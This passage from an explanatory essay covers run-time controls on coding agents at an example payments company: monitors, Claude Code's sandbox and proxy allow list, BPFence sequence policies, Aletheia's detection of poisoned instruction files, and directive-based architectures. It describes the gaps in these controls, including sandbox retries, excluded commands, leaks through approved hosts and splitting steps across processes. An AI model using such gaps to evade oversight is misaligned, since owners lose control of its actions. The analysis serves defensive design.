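An agent that cannot add a payment provider's address under `deploy/` may store it in another file, where the gate accepts it. But wherever the address is stored, the payment service has to open a connection to it before sending a customer record. The owners could therefore limit what the code can do when it runs instead of judging the code itself. They could use a monitor, which watches a program's actions as they happen and can stop any of them, or a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files, network and processes that a program and its child processes can reach.

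### What a monitor can enforce

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* also applies its action-based model to monitors. The owners specify which sequences of actions are forbidden, and any continuation of a forbidden sequence is forbidden too. Before each action, the monitor checks whether adding it to the sequence so far would make a forbidden sequence, and stops the program if it would.

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only stop programs enforces only safety properties, which are requirements that are violated at a definite moment and can't be repaired afterward. One example is "Send no customer record to an outside address", which is violated when the record goes out. Such a monitor can't enforce "Answer every refund request eventually", because an answer could always come later. A deadline would create a definite moment of violation, but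 stopping the program then wouldn't produce the answer. The monitor also can't enforce confidentiality in Pérez-Acle's sense, because that compares what a program publishes for two values of a secret, and a monitor observes only one run.

Even for a safety property, the monitor must be able to compute its verdicts. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proves that an exact monitor, one that stops every violation and nothing else, exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences is decidable. If some procedure decides the set, the monitor can run it before each action. Conversely, anyone with an exact monitor can decide whether a sequence is forbidden by giving the monitor its actions one at a time and checking whether all of them are allowed.

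This condition is much easier to meet than the one for gates. A gate has to predict every action the code will take, whereas the monitor checks only a finite record and the next action. The set of sequences that contain a message to an outside address is decidable, because anyone can search a finite sequence for such a message.

A monitor can stop the template that defeated every gate, which sends a customer record only if a simulated program halts. The monitor doesn't need to know whether the simulated program halts, because it can block the record when the template tries to send it. If the simulation never ends, the template never tries to send the record.

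The monitor's disadvantage is that it acts late. A gate blocks a faulty change while the developer is at work, but a monitor may stop the nightly report at 2 a.m., after half the recipients have received it.

The result also requires that the owners can list the harmful actions and that the monitor can observe and stop each of them. If the owners instead want to prevent an agent from saving harmful code, the monitor has to judge the file's contents, as a gate does, because saving a file is an ordinary action. If the set of forbidden contents is undecidable, no exact monitor exists either. A monitor on the machine that later runs the file could still stop the harmful action.

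### One allow list and four forms of a library

An allow list for network connections can block the error reports that `sheetwriter` sends without identifying the library.

Claude Code's sandbox includes such a list. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command has no direct route to the network. Its connections go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the requested host name against the allowed domains. The list is empty unless the owners add domains to it. The company could put a similar limit on the machine that produces the nightly report, allowing it to connect only to the company's own database and mail server.

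An error report needs a connection to the library developers' host. That host is the same whether an agent declared `sheetwriter` in the manifest, vendored it without declaring it, pasted its functions into another file or faithfully rewrote it, so the proxy blocks the connection in all four cases. The limit also covers more than a rule about commands does. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, an older guide, explains that the restrictions apply to every script and program that a command starts, so they would apply to whatever `python nightly_report.py` runs.

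Some legitimate tools do not work under these limits. Anthropic notes that most database drivers ignore the proxy settings and so cannot connect even to an allowed host, and that the container program Docker is incompatible with the sandbox. Users can exclude such commands from the sandbox, but an excluded command runs with the user's full access. Each exclusion also brings back the weaknesses of command rules, because Claude Code recognises excluded commands by their text and an agent may be able to edit a script that an excluded command runs.

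The defaults leave other gaps. Users have to turn the sandbox on, and it does not run on native Windows. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it. When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may request to retry it outside the sandbox, and an allow rule that matches the command approves the retry without a prompt. Administrators can turn off these retries and make Claude Code exit if the sandbox is unavailable. A company that relies on the sandbox as a hard constraint needs both settings.

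### Two routes to the same file

According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for staff and students, Claude Code can reach a file through its built-in file tools, which permission rules control, or through a shell command, which the sandbox limits. The guide warns that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other, and that the most common mistake is to assume the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

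Suppose a developer's machine holds a file of real customers, `customers.csv`, that no agent should read. The table combines the guide with Anthropic's documentation.

| Route to `customers.csv` | Deny rule for reading, sandbox off | Sandbox read limit only | Deny rule for reading, sandbox on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in file-reading tool | Blocked | Not covered | Blocked |
| The command `cat customers.csv` | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
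| A Python script that opens the file | Not covered | Blocked | Blocked |
| A helper program that Claude Code starts itself, such as one for its status line | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The last column is the strongest because, as Anthropic explains, Claude Code merges the paths in permission rules into the sandbox's configuration, so one deny rule can cover both routes. Without such a rule, the sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer by default, including files that hold login keys. To restrict helper programs as well, owners have to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

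The two controls also differ in who can loosen them. According to the University of Vermont, users cannot override an administrator's deny rule but can widen the sandbox's read limits, because permission to read overrides a denial. But Anthropic says that the rule for the narrower path takes precedence, and that administrators can make Claude Code ignore read permissions set by anyone else. Owners can test their installed version to see how it behaves.

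File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic warns that an agent influenced by an attacker could send out login keys if it had no network limits, and could escape the sandbox and regain network access if it had no file limits.

### Limits that depend on earlier events

Most operating-system limits apply to each action separately, but whether an action is harmful can depend on what came before it. Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, presents BPFence, which enforces rules about sequences of actions. His main example is an intruder who reads a login key, connects to another machine and then starts a program. Many services do each of these things legitimately. A BPFence policy records the first two events and, if they happened in that order, kills the process when it tries to start a program.

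BPFence compiles each policy into small eBPF programs, so the monitor itself has to pass the eBPF verifier. Some of the kernel's attachment points run a monitor before an operation completes, when the kernel can still block it, while others run it afterwards, when the monitor can only raise an alarm. BPFence rejects any policy that tries to block an operation at one of these later points, so the owner learns before installation that the rule cannot work.

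The payments company could forbid any process that has read `customers.csv` from connecting to an outside host. This rule would be closer to the owners' requirement than an allow list, because it links the data to the connection. It would also block some harmless work, such as uploading a public image after reading the file. If the records are in a database instead, the kernel can detect the connection to the database but not which table the program reads.

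Galletta proves that his monitors miss no violation of the written policy and raise no false alarms, but he assumes that nobody evades a known policy, for example by splitting the steps among several processes. He tested BPFence on seven case studies based on real attacks, none of which involved a coding agent doing routine work.

### Finding permissions that a task does not need

Any of these limits can be too wide, and owners often do not know exactly what a task needs. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that finds this out by experiment. The tool examines instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which an attacker may have altered so that agents request unnecessary access. A language model lists the permissions a file asks for. The tool then runs the task with all of them, and again with each one removed in turn. If the result passes the same tests without a permission,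 the task did not need it, and the tool flags the file.

In one example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the instruction file includes a step to upload an archive first. The upload needs permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to a specific host. The renaming succeeds without the connection, so the tool reports the permission to connect as unnecessary.

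Shi and colleagues detected all 314 attack files in their test set and wrongly flagged 3 of the 85 harmless files (3.5%). A check took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. With so few harmless files, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be from about 1% to 10%. All the attack files came from one benchmark, so other kinds of attack may be harder to detect.

The payments company could use the same method to narrow its sandbox. It would need good tests, because a permission that matters only at the end of the financial year will look unnecessary in a test that covers one night. Removing permissions one at a time can also mislead. If a task can use either of two tools, it will succeed if either one is removed but fail if both are.

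The method also cannot detect misuse of a permission the task needs. The nightly report stops working if it loses access to the database or the mail server, so the experiment would mark both permissions as necessary. It would produce the same result for the harmless March version and the leaking April one.

### What leaves through an approved connection

Limits on effects do not solve the whole problem, even though a program can do harm only by acting. The operating system can detect a connection to a host but not "sending a customer record", and the connection is a proxy for the harm, just as a file path is. Here is how an allow list containing every host that the programs need for ordinary work would treat four of the company's leaks.

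| Leak | Where the program connects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `sheetwriter` sends an error report | The library's developers | Blocked |
| The nightly report gives the consultant customers' names | The company's mail server, which forwards the message | Allowed |
| The customer archive goes to the wrong storage firm | The firm that holds the company's public images | Allowed |
| The Sunday test log contains a customer's record | The firm that stores the logs | Allowed |

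Separate allow lists would help in one of these cases. If the archive ran as its own job, its list would not need to include the image firm. The other two leaks use the connections their programs are supposed to use.

Anthropic's announcement of the sandbox says that network isolation prevents an agent under an attacker's influence from leaking sensitive information, but its guide to sandbox environments warns that any setup with outgoing network access can still leak data the agent can read. The warning is more accurate, because an approved host can receive a forbidden record. The proxy also does not inspect encrypted connections by default. It relies on the host name the program supplies, so code may be able to reach unlisted hosts, as Anthropic notes.

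In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) give a general condition for a check of this kind to be exact: situations that require different decisions must look different to it. A sound check has to refuse whenever what it observes is consistent with an unacceptable situation. The March and April reports both appear to the proxy as a connection to the mail server, so it has to accept both or refuse both. A check on the mail server that compared recipients with the report's columns might tell them apart.

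A change can cause harm without sending data anywhere unusual. Suppose an agent's change makes the service pay a shop twice for one order. Each payment is a write to the payments table, like every correct payment. A database rule against two payments for the same order would stop this mistake, but not a fee that is 1% too high. Someone has to anticipate each error and write a rule for it that the database can check.

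A limit also covers only the machine that enforces it. A sandbox on a developer's laptop does not restrict the build server or the payment service that later run the same code. The company would have to configure and maintain limits in all three places.

### The argument for governing effects by architecture

A more ambitious proposal would change how people write the programs. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) compares what a system can do with what its rules cover. The rules govern real abilities only where the two overlap. Abilities that no rule covers create risk, and McCann calls rules about abilities the system doesn't have theatre. At the payments company, the ban on download tools covers one way of reaching the network, but no rule covers Python's ability to open a connection itself.

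McCann argues that adding rules one by one will never make the two sets match. He proposes that programs should only compute, with no means of sending a message or writing to a database themselves. To cause an effect, a program produces a directive, a structured request such as "send this report to this address". A single component checks every directive and carries out those it permits. The check reads the fields of a finite record, so it is syntactic and Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

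To show the danger of partial coverage, he calculates that a series of 100 actions has a 63% chance of including at least one unchecked action if a monitor covers 99% of the ways to act and each action independently has a 1% chance of falling outside that coverage. The arithmetic is right, but real actions are not independent, because an agent may use the same few covered tools thousands of times. An unchecked action may also be harmless.

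McCann also claims that no monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will break a policy. This is compatible with the theorem about exact monitors, because such a monitor can wait until the program requests an action and then check it. The action can't always be predicted from the program's text, since the program may never reach it. Part of the apparent disagreement is also terminology, as McCann calls a mechanism that can block actions a "governance boundary" instead of a monitor.

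*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) develops the proposal for an agent that handles 200 refund requests a day. Each proposed refund is a record with an action, a target and details such as the amount. The checking component can allow it, deny it or refer it to someone else, and logs the decision before any refund goes out. The owners can later apply a new policy to the log to see which past refunds it would have refused, without running the agent again.

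For the nightly report, a directive could list the recipients and the columns. The component could then accept the March version and refuse the April one, which an allow list for hosts cannot do. This works only if the directive's fields contain what determines the harm and the component can trust them. If the program supplies the report as finished text and labels it "totals only", the label is another proxy for the content. Having the component fetch the listed columns itself would be safer.

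McCann acknowledges that a system built this way will enforce even a bad policy, and that owners cannot add the design to an existing program as another layer. The payment service would need a new architecture, and so would many of the outside packages it uses. His company, Mashin, has published 454 machine-checked theorems supporting the design. They prove that every effect in the model passes through the check, but they do not prove that the check recognises a customer record or a wrong payment.

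### What to refuse, limit and send to a person

The payments company can start by refusing a few changes based on their form. It should ban agents from editing the gate's configuration or the settings under `deploy/`, and refuse vendored packages that the manifest does not declare. Developers can predict these refusals and plan around them.

Run-time limits should control network connections, file access and the use of secrets, because these limits apply however an agent writes the code. Each job should have its own short list of hosts it can connect to and only the credentials it needs.

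A person should decide whether to allow a change that sends data to a new recipient, adds a column of customer data to a report, or affects how the service calculates payments. The decision depends on facts that may not be in any file, such as who owns an address and what the company has promised its customers. When someone edits the list of recipients or the list of columns, the gate can send the edit to a colleague who did not request it. In April, that colleague would need to see the new column beside the address added in March.
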